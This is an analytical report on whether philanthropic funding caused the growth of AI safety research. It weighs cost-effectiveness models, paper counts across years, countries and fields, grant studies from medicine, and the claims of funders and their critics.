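| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years added | Cost per adjusted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | about $35 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | about $310 |
| Competition to detect hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | about $2,900 |
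| One talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | about $6,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | about $29,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | about $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | about $209,000 |

One scientist working for one year counts as 84 adjusted years, because the center assumed that this person was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The workshop's 360 adjusted years therefore equal about four such scientists working for a year. Adjusted years can't be converted into a number of papers or added to a headcount.

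The results depend most on how much an event changes what people later study. For the competition, the Center for AI Safety assumed that 2% of later research by the scientists, professors and doctoral students who took part would shift to the competition's topic. It also assumed slight shifts for the workshop and the social event. The center got these figures by asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting the answers for consistency, which it concedes "is not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

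The center counted anyone who stayed at the social event for more than about five minutes as an attendee. A commenter who examined the code calculated that, according to it, the event would raise the relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257, and add about half an adjusted research year per person. The commenter found this surprising for a single social event, and also noticed that the code seemed to use 400 attendees in one place and an average of about 312 in another.

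If the workshop's effect were half as large, it would cost about $610 per adjusted year, still roughly a tenth of the cost of paying the talented scientist. The effect would have to be about 19 times smaller for the workshop to lose its advantage, but a guess about a very slight change could easily be wrong by that much, and one workshop might have no effect at all. The center itself says that plausible views about which topics are relevant could change the results by a factor of more than a thousand.

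The discount the center applies to later research mainly affects how it values programmes for students. It values research 20% less for each year of delay, reasoning that early work in a young field attracts others. At that rate, six research years done eight years from now are worth about as much as one done today. A funder who expected future research to be more useful, because it could study more advanced systems, would value programmes for undergraduates and school students much more highly.

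These models can help a funder choose between a workshop and a fellowship, and they let others challenge its assumptions. They are not evidence that workshops caused the field to grow, because the effect on people's research is an assumption in the calculation. As a better approach for future work, the center suggested comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of similar researchers who did not take part.

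### People who would have come later anyway

Respondents often say a programme saved them time. One of Bergal's colleagues told her they would probably have ended up in AI governance eventually, but that a career grant and a fellowship got them there much faster. Among the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

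As with papers, the number of researchers a programme has added depends on when you count. Suppose a programme brings in 100 people in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, then closes, and that without it each of them would have entered the field exactly one year later.

| End of year | In the field with the programme | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
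| 2 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

Suppose a programme brings each participant into the field a year earlier than they would otherwise have joined. At the end of the third year, the field has more than twice as many people as it would have had without the programme. A year later, it has no more than it would have had anyway. Alumni surveyed in either year would give the same answers, since all of them could truthfully say that the programme had brought them in a year early.

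The programme still added 700 years of work, one for each person, and some of that work might have drawn in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. But a fast-growing field always has many recent arrivals, so programmes that only bring people in sooner can appear to account for much of its size for as long as the growth continues.

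## Comparisons over time, between countries and between fields

People can't reliably say what they would have done without a programme, but comparing groups that received different amounts of field-building money may help show how much of the growth funding caused. If funders caused most of it, safety research should have grown fastest in the years, countries and fields that got most of their money. But in every comparison available so far, the groups also differed in other ways.

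### Timing

At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share of papers on AI safety rose slowly from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022, when philanthropists made nearly all the grants for this research. It then jumped from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Projecting the earlier trend forward gives a rough idea of how much of the later growth went beyond it.

| Assumption about growth after 2022 | Safety share in 2025 | Safety papers in 2025 |
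|---|---|---|
| Same yearly percentage growth as in 2020–2022 (16%) | 1.5% | about 185 |
| Same yearly rise in percentage points as in 2019–2022 | 1.6% | about 195 |
| Same yearly percentage growth as in 2019–2022 (42%) | 2.8% | about 340 |
| What happened | 6.1% | 744 |

On these projections, the earlier trend accounts for between a quarter and just under half of the 2025 papers. The other 400 to 560 papers must have had a cause that appeared or grew stronger after 2022. The range is wide because the projections start from a few dozen papers. Funders can't take credit for all of the earlier trend, because companies were also hiring safety researchers in those years.

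ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and submission deadlines help to explain why the jump at the conferences came more than a year later. The deadline for ICLR 2023 was in September 2022, and the deadline for ICML 2023 was in January 2023. By Silva and Oduro's venue figures, those two conferences accepted 3,401 of the 6,619 papers in the 2023 total, so about half of that year's papers were submitted before the release or at most two months after it. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all three deadlines fell well after the release, and the safety share nearly tripled that year.

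Preprints appear sooner, and the arXiv keyword count had already more than doubled in 2023. ETO also reported "an especially big jump" that year in its broad count, which includes preprints.

Training takes much longer to affect publications, so the jump could also be a delayed result of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's recorded technical funding peaked in 2021, and a student who started a doctorate that year might have begun to publish regularly in 2024. But training programmes and fellowships admit new people every year, so their effects should build up gradually, which would more easily explain a steady rise in the share than a near-tripling in one year.

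Agent foundations can help to separate the effect of funding from that of language models, because it doesn't need language models and was one of the first subjects that safety donors supported. Silva and Oduro put it at 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025, which works out to six papers and about eight, respectively. The venues nearly tripled in size over that period, so the topic shrank as a share of AI research while the rest of safety research grew rapidly.

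This suggests that having language models to study mattered a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Donors had also become more interested in research on real models, and MIRI, the main organization working on agent foundations, turned from technical research to policy and communication in 2024. Many agent foundations researchers also published outside the main conferences.

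The timing makes it unlikely that the number of papers simply followed the amount of grant money. But it doesn't rule out that researchers trained with earlier grants were the first to see what could be done with language models, and that others followed them.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so the loss of its Future Fund, a major funder, looks like a natural experiment. The number of safety papers at the three conferences more than doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. If safety research depended heavily on philanthropy, output should have fallen.

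The effect of losing FTX's grants is hard to isolate, because ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Any fall in output caused by the lost grants would have coincided with the largest boost the field had ever received. Other funding also grew, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than doubled its total giving in 2023 and the British and American governments announced their first large programmes.

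The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months when it collapsed, so few researchers had come to depend on its money. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from it in July 2022, but Redwood's main subject, AI control, accounts for very few conference papers. Losing such a grant would therefore barely change a count of those papers.

Even a large effect on grantees would be hard to see in the totals. At most 6% of the safety papers at the three conferences name a philanthropic funder. If that share held in 2024 and the collapse halved the number of such papers, it would have lowered the total by about 3%, or 11 or 12 papers, in a year when the total rose by 269.

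A better study would follow individual applicants. The bankruptcy stopped payments on a date unrelated to the quality of anyone's research, so the study could compare applicants who had already received their grants with those who had been promised money and never got it. Some of the second group found replacement funding, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

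### Countries

Most philanthropic money for AI safety went to the United States, but under ETO's broad definition, American safety research grew more slowly than that of any other leading country. AI research as a whole also grew at very different rates across countries, so it is fairer to compare each country's growth in safety research with its growth in all AI research. ETO publishes both growth rates for nine of the ten countries that produce the most safety articles.

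| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth of the safety share | Average safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 23% | 4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 48% | 3.2% |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | 66% | 3.4% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 67% | 3.9% |
| France | 109% | 11% | 88% | 2.9% |
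| Japan | 130% | 14% | 102% | 1.6% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 112% | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 407% | 1.2% |

In the United States, for example, the share grew by 23% (1.66 ÷ 1.35 = 1.23). The gaps between countries are much smaller after adjusting for the growth of AI research, but the United States still comes last. Britain, where several of the earliest safety institutes opened, comes second to last.

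The countries with the lowest safety shares tended to have the fastest growth, which often happens when latecomers take up a subject that is established elsewhere. These figures are therefore weaker evidence against the funders' influence than they first appear. If output grew at a steady rate in each country, the American share rose from about 4.0% to 5.0%, the Chinese share from 0.9% to 1.9% and the Indian share from 0.4% to 2.0%. In percentage points, the United States and China gained almost the same amount.

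Chinese researchers have also outpaced American ones in subjects that safety donors ignore. ETO found that research on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology, grew by 268% in China and 28% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. China's growth factor was 2.9 times the American one, compared with 2.8 times for safety research. The gap in safety research therefore needs no explanation specific to safety, and it is not evidence that American grants failed.

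Someone defending the funders could point to the level of American output instead of its growth. Authors at American institutions contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, while those at Chinese institutions contributed to 12% and 25%. The American share is also higher among the most-cited tenth of safety articles (30%) than among the most-cited tenth of AI articles (24%).

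Germany makes this argument less convincing. Its average safety share is higher than Britain's, although field-builders gave it much less attention. ETO ranks the Technical University of Munich among the ten organisations with the most safety articles, and Robert Bosch is German too. Countries with strong engineering industries may produce a lot of research on safety in the broad sense for reasons unrelated to field-building.

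The main weakness of the comparison is its broad definition of AI safety. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 370 safety papers worldwide in 2024 under a narrow definition. If growth was steady, the United States produced about 2,500 articles that year under ETO's definition. Even if all 370 papers had American authors, they would make up only about 15% of the American total, so grants could transform the narrow field without much effect on these figures.

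Comparing countries is also a poor way to separate people whom funders influenced from those they didn't, because a researcher in Beijing can build on a paper from Berkeley or write one with somebody there. Some articles in ETO's data also lack information about where their authors work. A useful test would need yearly counts of narrow safety papers by country, along with the grants that went to each country.

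### Safety beside AI ethics

AI ethics is a more natural comparison because its researchers publish at many of the same conferences, so the growth of those conferences affects both fields. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. The figures come from Silva and Oduro's counts for ten venues.

| Share of accepted papers | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
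|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.49% (34 papers) | 6.36% (1,282 papers) | +5.87 points |
| Ethics | 4.58% (318 papers) | 6.02% (1,213 papers) | +1.44 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 4.43 points |

The ten venues accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, of which 1,282 were about safety. If safety's share had risen only as much as that of ethics, they would have accepted about 389 safety papers, or about 893 fewer (4.43% of all the papers accepted).

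The result depends on what "as much as" means. If the number of safety papers had grown 3.8-fold, as ethics papers did, there would have been 130 in 2025, about 1,150 fewer than there were. The first method attributes 70% of the 2025 safety papers to whatever made safety different from ethics, and the second attributes 90%. The two methods differ this much because safety began with about a ninth as many papers as ethics.

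Neither figure measures the effect of funders. The calculation would isolate that effect only if the two fields' shares would have moved in parallel without funders. That condition doesn't hold, because language models, company hiring, government money and public attention clearly affected the two fields unequally.

Language models gave safety researchers a new kind of system to attack, constrain and analyze. Ethics researchers already had many deployed systems to study, and their mix of topics hardly changed. Silva and Oduro found that the share of ethics papers on fairness stayed near 40% and the share on privacy near 22%.

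Under their sorting rules, more papers also count as safety as researchers take up language models. Methods for training a model without exposing private data count as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a large language model count as safety. Work on social bias in language models normally counts as ethics, but it counts as safety if its main concern is a topic such as red-teaming or guardrails. A privacy or bias researcher who switches to language models could therefore move from the ethics count to the safety count. Each paper that shifts this way widens the gap by two, although the total amount of research stays the same.

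The usual check for parallel paths compares the groups before the treatment began. That isn't possible here, because field-building money began to flow in 2015 and these counts start in 2020. The counts do show roughly when the gap opened. Safety's share rose by one point between 2020 and 2023. Ethics stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout, so it could have gained more than safety or slightly less over those years. Nearly all of the 4.43 points therefore date from after 2023, which fits language models as the cause better than a decade of grants.

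The comparison between safety and ethics also depends on the choice of venues and definitions. At the seven machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers by 2025 while safety reached 6.4%, so safety's relative gain there was larger than 4.43 points. A broader definition of safety changes the relative size of the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, whereas Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Much of the research added by the broader definition, such as robustness work, never depended on safety donors.

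### Safety beside language-model research

Comparing safety research with language-model research partly removes the effect of ChatGPT. By ETO's count, articles on large language models grew 9.9-fold between 2019 and 2024, while safety papers at the three main conferences grew 41-fold. If safety papers had grown only as fast as language-model research, the conferences would have accepted 89 of them in 2024 instead of 370.

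That leaves 281 papers to be explained by other causes, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the classifier had missed ten safety papers in 2019, the 89 would become 187. ETO's figure covers journals and preprints as well as conferences, and its starting year includes research on models that could barely hold a conversation. Safety researchers had little to study in those models, so safety research could easily have grown faster than language-model research once better models arrived, even without grants.

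The comparison can also understate funders' effect. If early safety research helped make chatbots useful, as the history of training on human feedback suggests, then funders contributed a little to the growth of language-model research, and subtracting that growth would remove part of their effect.

### What grants have done in other sciences

Economists have found better comparisons in medical research, where public agencies score thousands of proposals and fund those above a cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Proposals just above and just below the cutoff are of similar quality, so comparing their outcomes helps separate the effect of the money from the ability of the scientists who win it.

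A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A typical applicant near the funding cutoff would therefore have published about 14 papers in those years without the grant (1 ÷ 0.07). Jacob and Lefgren argue that the effect is small because funding is competitive and unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. Because much of the $1.7 million replaced other grants, it is not the cost of producing a paper.

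If the same 7% applied to the 120 conference papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy, only about eight of them would not have been written without its money. That is probably too low for the early years, when a safety researcher who was turned down had few other places to apply. Jacob and Lefgren also counted papers on any subject, so their figure leaves out safety papers that a grant can add by changing what a scientist works on, even if she publishes no more than before.

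Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has studied how much money it takes to change a scientist's subject. NIH sometimes sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites proposals. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary of the research, compares winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. According to the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, proposals go to review groups organised by scientific subject but compete for the budgets of institutes organised by disease. Two proposals with the same score can therefore have different chances if one institute has more money that year.

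Applicants who won NIH grants published more than those who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years. If safety grants work the same way, the direct effect of the 2015 grant round was mostly over before the main conference counts became large enough to be useful.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it would take for them to change direction. He concluded that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, which is more than any common NIH grant offers. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives an earlier version of the estimate, in which a change of one standard deviation requires four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

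The figures are fairly consistent. If quadrupling a grant costs an extra $1 million a year, the original grant must be about $330,000 a year. Jacob and Lefgren's $1.7 million, spread over five years, is $340,000 a year. An extra $1 million a year for four years also comes to $4 million, although the two estimates describe the size of the change in different ways. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), still concludes that switching is expensive, but adds that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

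The Future of Life Institute's ordinary research grants in 2015 averaged about $160,000, a twenty-fifth of Myers's $4 million. By his estimates, that was too little to persuade an established scientist to change direction substantially, yet about 300 teams applied. The most likely explanation is that most of them already worked on something close to the subject. This is consistent with the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's research, which says that scientists responded much more to funding calls that resembled their existing work.

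The $4 million figure is unlikely to apply to AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new staff and years of new expertise. A machine-learning researcher who moves from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots can keep most of her methods, and ChatGPT and its competitors made the move easier still. Students and recent graduates also have less to give up than the heads of established laboratories, and field-builders spend much of their money on them. Some field-building grants pay explicitly for a change of career, whereas Myers knew of no research grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change their focus.

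*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and losers of a Russian grant competition in medicine and finds no effect on the number of articles or citations. Adding similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect, but the paper attributes it to the normal development of young scientists who already published a lot and would have pulled ahead without a grant. Evaluators of a training programme that picks the most promising applicants could easily mistake the same pattern for an effect of the programme.

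### Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

The best feasible study for AI safety would apply the NIH research's method to a safety funder or training programme, comparing the later safety papers of applicants it narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, already has much of the data the study would need. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. MATS scored them, advanced about 600 to the final stage, made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a 584-entry record of fellows' later papers and citations. The study would also need the same record for rejected applicants, which somebody could compile from public sources.

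Selection seems noisy enough to allow a fair comparison between applicants near the cutoff. According to MATS, application information explains at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Two of its three cohort figures (8%, 34% and 26%) exceed that, but all three are low. The ranking of two applicants near the cutoff is therefore probably a poor guide to which of them would do better research.

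Comparing applicants just above and just below the numerical cut-off for the final stage would not work well, because getting just above it hardly improved anyone's chance of a place. Mentors almost never chose applicants from the bottom of the 600. The waiting list is more useful, although each mentor ranks applicants separately and no single score decides who gets in.

One cohort would be too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose half of the 63 people on the waiting list would publish a safety paper within two years. Comparing them with 60 fellows who only just got in would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 25 percentage points. Combining five cohorts of that size would lower this threshold to about 11 points.

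Some rejected applicants reapply to MATS and get in, and others join a different fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another. If many people on the waiting list receive similar training elsewhere, the comparison will measure the advantage of MATS over other programmes and understate the effect of training in general.

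Competition for jobs could cause the opposite error. Suppose 60 fellows and 60 narrowly rejected applicants are competing for the same 50 safety jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 25. With it, the fellows get 40 and the others get 10. Comparing the groups would suggest that the fellowship added 30 people to the field, although the field gains 50 either way. Counting papers instead of jobs reduces this problem, because one person's paper is less likely to prevent another's.

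The method also measures the effect only on applicants near the admission cutoff. Some organisers think a few exceptional participants produce most of a programme's benefit, and this comparison would leave them out. But exceptional applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so their achievements may owe less to the programme than a borderline fellow's do.

A lottery among the best applicants would avoid several of these problems. Kidd objects that MATS mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if they couldn't, and that results would take six to 18 months to appear. Neither objection applies to studying past applicants, which would not change who gets a place. Programmes would have to protect applicants' privacy, because people who applied for a fellowship may not have agreed to the use of their details in later research.

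No funder appears to have published a study of this kind on AI safety. As of 2026, none of 17 prominent training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS but never released them, so outsiders don't know whether they included rejected applicants. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, says it aims to publish such a comparison for its next cohort.

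## Funders' claims and critical studies of their influence

Nobody has published a comparison of accepted and rejected grant applicants, so most claims about what the funding achieved come from people with a stake in the answer. Funders describe their successes, while critics say a small circle of donors has too much power. Both offer useful evidence, but little of it is about how many papers exist because of the funding.

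### What the funders claim

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that its early commitment to AI safety "has contributed to increased awareness of the associated risks". This is a weak claim, since even a minor cause contributes to an outcome. Open Philanthropy's examples are mostly about policy and publicity. The Center for AI Safety, a grantee, organised a widely reported statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and other grantees contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and the American executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy did not claim to have increased the number of academic papers.

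Later in the review, Berger made a stronger, counterfactual claim. He thought that without Open Philanthropy's field-building, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help in 2023, and policymakers would have been slower to act. He offered this as an opinion and gave no figures. It is plausible because Open Philanthropy had been funding these people since 2015, when few other grantmakers were interested. But Berger also wrote that the level of public interest in 2023 had surprised the organisation, which suggests that most of the new awareness had another cause.

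By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was looking for more donors, and its language was more confident. It presented a list of past grants as "wins" and as proof that well-targeted philanthropy can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI".

| Grantee | Claimed result | Missing counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Cybench, a test of hacking ability, is "a key fixture" in checks before models are released | Would companies or governments have built a similar test? |
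| Epoch AI | It "helped fill the gap" in public data on AI progress | Would anyone else have paid for the data? |
| Redwood Research | It "pioneered" safeguards that work even if a model tries to subvert them | How soon would others have started? |
| BlueDot Impact | Its courses have trained more than 4,500 professionals | How many took up safety work because of a course? |

These are mostly outputs, which cannot show that the risk fell. Coefficient Giving argues the case for Epoch best, because it explains that companies often have little commercial incentive to publish such data, so the work might not otherwise exist.

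The same appeal weakens any claim that Coefficient Giving caused most of the field's growth. Coefficient Giving wrote that AI progress had "significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety". It was also glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been active while Coefficient Giving's own technical grants lagged. Other donors therefore paid for some of the work that Coefficient Giving might have funded.

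### Studies of the field's culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as an epistemic culture, a community with shared ways of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as evidence. They trace how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They also examine four ways the community develops and passes on these ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

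Silva and Oduro cite this work for the observation that the community's researchers share commitments, methods and "overlapping funding networks". This overlap is easy to confirm from grant records, but it doesn't show that funders created the community, since two groups with the same donor might both have existed without it and a donor can arrive after a community has formed. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in detail and did not explore parallel ones in depth, so their study can't show whether that community's funding is more concentrated than is usual in a young field.

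The abstract of a talk Ahmed gave at Princeton, published by Princeton CITP, contains the bolder inference that the spread of the community's members through industry, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". People in such jobs probably have influence. The study would need career histories to show whether grants put them there, and a comparison group to show how many would have reached similar positions anyway.

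Prize competitions are the clearest of the four ways money influences ideas, because the sponsor chooses the question. But a count of entries would not distinguish people who changed their research for the prize from people who submitted something they had already written.

### The argument from ideological roots

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, came from a group of overlapping movements. They call these movements the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connect the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics, partly through shared ideas about intelligence.

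Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and describes the bundle as a loosely connected set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. A loose label makes influence easy to find. If believing in any one of seven movements is enough, many donors, founders and researchers will fit, including some who disagree about whether to build AGI at all.

Even an accurate history of the ideas would not measure the effect of donors' money. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres are concerned with what large technology companies spend on AGI, not with philanthropic grants for safety papers. Their argument still bears on attribution, because if the same ideas motivated both the donors and the founders of AI companies, then company safety teams and philanthropic grants have a common cause and should not be treated as wholly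 independent.

### Did safety displace ethics?

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety came to overshadow AI ethics "through political and monetary influence". Their evidence is the titles and abstracts of conference papers, which contain no information about funding. They set out three expectations in advance and said which results would contradict them, a good practice that few studies of the field follow. The expectations were about where research on racial harm appears, what evidence safety researchers use and how they describe harm to Black people. None was about money, so the study did not test the claim about monetary influence.

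Ethics research also grew, but more slowly than safety research. Safety may still have taken political attention from ethics, as Silva and Oduro believe, but testing that would require looking at legislation, government budgets or news coverage.

AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to act if a model becomes too capable in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. Most of these frameworks have no equivalent trigger for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover some discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests then shape which research can get funded and published. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it by checking whether papers on the listed dangers increased after the frameworks appeared. But the companies write the frameworks, so donors could affect research this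 way only by first influencing what the companies write.

### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about existential risk from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025), a *Fortune* article, reports Weiss-Blatt's earlier estimate that a small circle of philanthropists had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing that risk. They included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion, counting both past grants and projected giving.

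Including projections can greatly change such a total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects the funders it follows to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion alone would make up more than a third of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total. Adding the *Bulletin*'s whole 2026 forecast to her earlier estimate would give about $2.8 billion, so projected giving for a single year could explain nearly all of the difference between her two totals.

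The headline figure is therefore far too large to use as the cost of the growth in papers up to 2025. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants from 2015 to 2024 total about a tenth of it, though other donors also gave.

Weiss-Blatt's earlier map also covered much more than research, listing hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, including groups that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. Adding research grants to campaign budgets makes sense for a study of political influence, but campaign budgets fund few conference papers. A total of philanthropic giving also leaves out the wages of company safety teams and the general science grants that support many university authors. These are the main alternative explanations for the growth in academic work. Grants from one funder to another can also be counted twice, though the *Bulletin* doubts that double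 counting changes the overall picture much in its own table.

Weiss-Blatt concludes from the concentration of donors that the ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in *Fortune* that it is more fragmented than that. The map shows organisations that use similar language, but they don't necessarily coordinate. Concentrated funding doesn't show whether a few donors created hundreds of groups or paid people who already wanted to do the work, as many of the roughly 300 applicants in 2015 apparently did.

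David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, took the argument much further. He claimed that donors' "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, and cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of grants. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had created public distrust, one would expect more people to give the donors' reasons for it.

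### A premise both sides share

Sacks and Coefficient Giving disagree about nearly everything here, but both think the money had a large effect, and each has an interest in believing this. Coefficient Giving needs prospective donors to believe that grants work. Sacks had launched his own political fund for AI by April 2026, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), and it helps his side if people believe that a few billionaires are behind hostility to the industry. The *Inquirer* also reports the accusation that safety donors promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors.

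Critics from AI ethics have their own reason to claim that money made safety dominant. If it did, that dominance is weak evidence of the research's merits, and different funding could reverse it. None of these motives makes a claim false, but when opponents all benefit from the same premise, their agreement adds little to the evidence for it.

Another group of critics doubts that philanthropists were the main promoters of talk about AI catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer damaging findings by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves from regulation by filling public debate with possible future risks. If he is right, this talk would have spread with much less help from donors, because the companies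 wanted it. Sacks, however, thinks it damages the industry.

### Would companies have done the research anyway?

The most serious challenge to the claims of both funders and critics is that AI companies needed much of this research for their products. A chatbot that ignores instructions or helps a customer make a weapon is a commercial problem, and businesses are reluctant to rely on a system whose decisions nobody can explain. On this view, training on human feedback, red-teaming and interpretability would have grown once companies had language models to sell, whatever philanthropists did.

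One of Coefficient Giving's own examples fits this argument. The funder supported Theorem, a research nonprofit that worked on proving AI-written code correct, which later became a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. The grant may have helped Theorem begin, but investors evidently came to see a market for the same work.

Commercial need is a much less convincing explanation for work on AI control, because few customers had reason to ask for it when Redwood began. Britain's AI Security Institute now works on it too. Companies would probably have started this work eventually, as they gave their models more freedom to act, so the grants to Redwood may have brought it forward by several years. Commercial need is also a better explanation for why companies do research than for why they publish results that competitors can read.

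Companies with similar products also differ a great deal in what they study. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to do far more interpretability research than most of their rivals. The gap should be smaller if customer demand alone explained it, so the convictions of founders and staff must account for some of it. Many of those people came from communities that early donors had supported, but it is unclear whether they would have done this research without that support.

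Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard it is to determine what funders caused. In the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked what would have happened without such support. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, because the seat on OpenAI's board had increased the company's attention to alignment. He thought the money mattered little compared with the people from effective altruism who went to work there, and that most of them would have done so without the grant.

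Greenblatt also guessed that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a larger effect than most people he talked to believed. Another participant, Nick Laing, argued that even a slight acceleration could outweigh any gain in safety. Karnofsky, who had held the board seat, was less enthusiastic than Greenblatt. In an interview quoted in the thread, he called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable", but thought the company was probably more concerned about AI risk than whichever company would have replaced it.

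These are all guesses by people close to the events. If Greenblatt's is roughly right, the safety community helped create the commercial need that supposedly made its research inevitable. It would then deserve some credit for the later growth of safety research and some blame for shortening the time available to do it.

### More research, earlier research or different research

Participants in this dispute often conflate three possible effects of the money. It may have increased the total amount of safety research, brought forward research that would have happened later, or changed which questions researchers study. A funder could achieve any one of these without the others. The grants to Redwood, for instance, may have done much more to bring research forward than to increase the total amount.

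Whether a grant made a field grow or only redirected it also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. If a grant persuades a researcher to write a paper on interpretability instead of one on fairness, AI research as a whole changes direction without growing, but the count of safety papers rises by one and the count of ethics papers falls by one. For safety to have displaced ethics, many researchers must have switched in this way, or many students must have chosen safety who would otherwise have chosen ethics. Researchers who switched could be looked for by checking what safety authors had published before.

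The critics have very little evidence about funders' effect on the volume of research. Their studies document donors, shared ideas and social ties, but none estimates how many additional papers the grants produced. The best-supported claims about timing come from the funders, particularly Berger's view that trained people were ready sooner. The critics' evidence is strongest on funders' influence over the direction of research.

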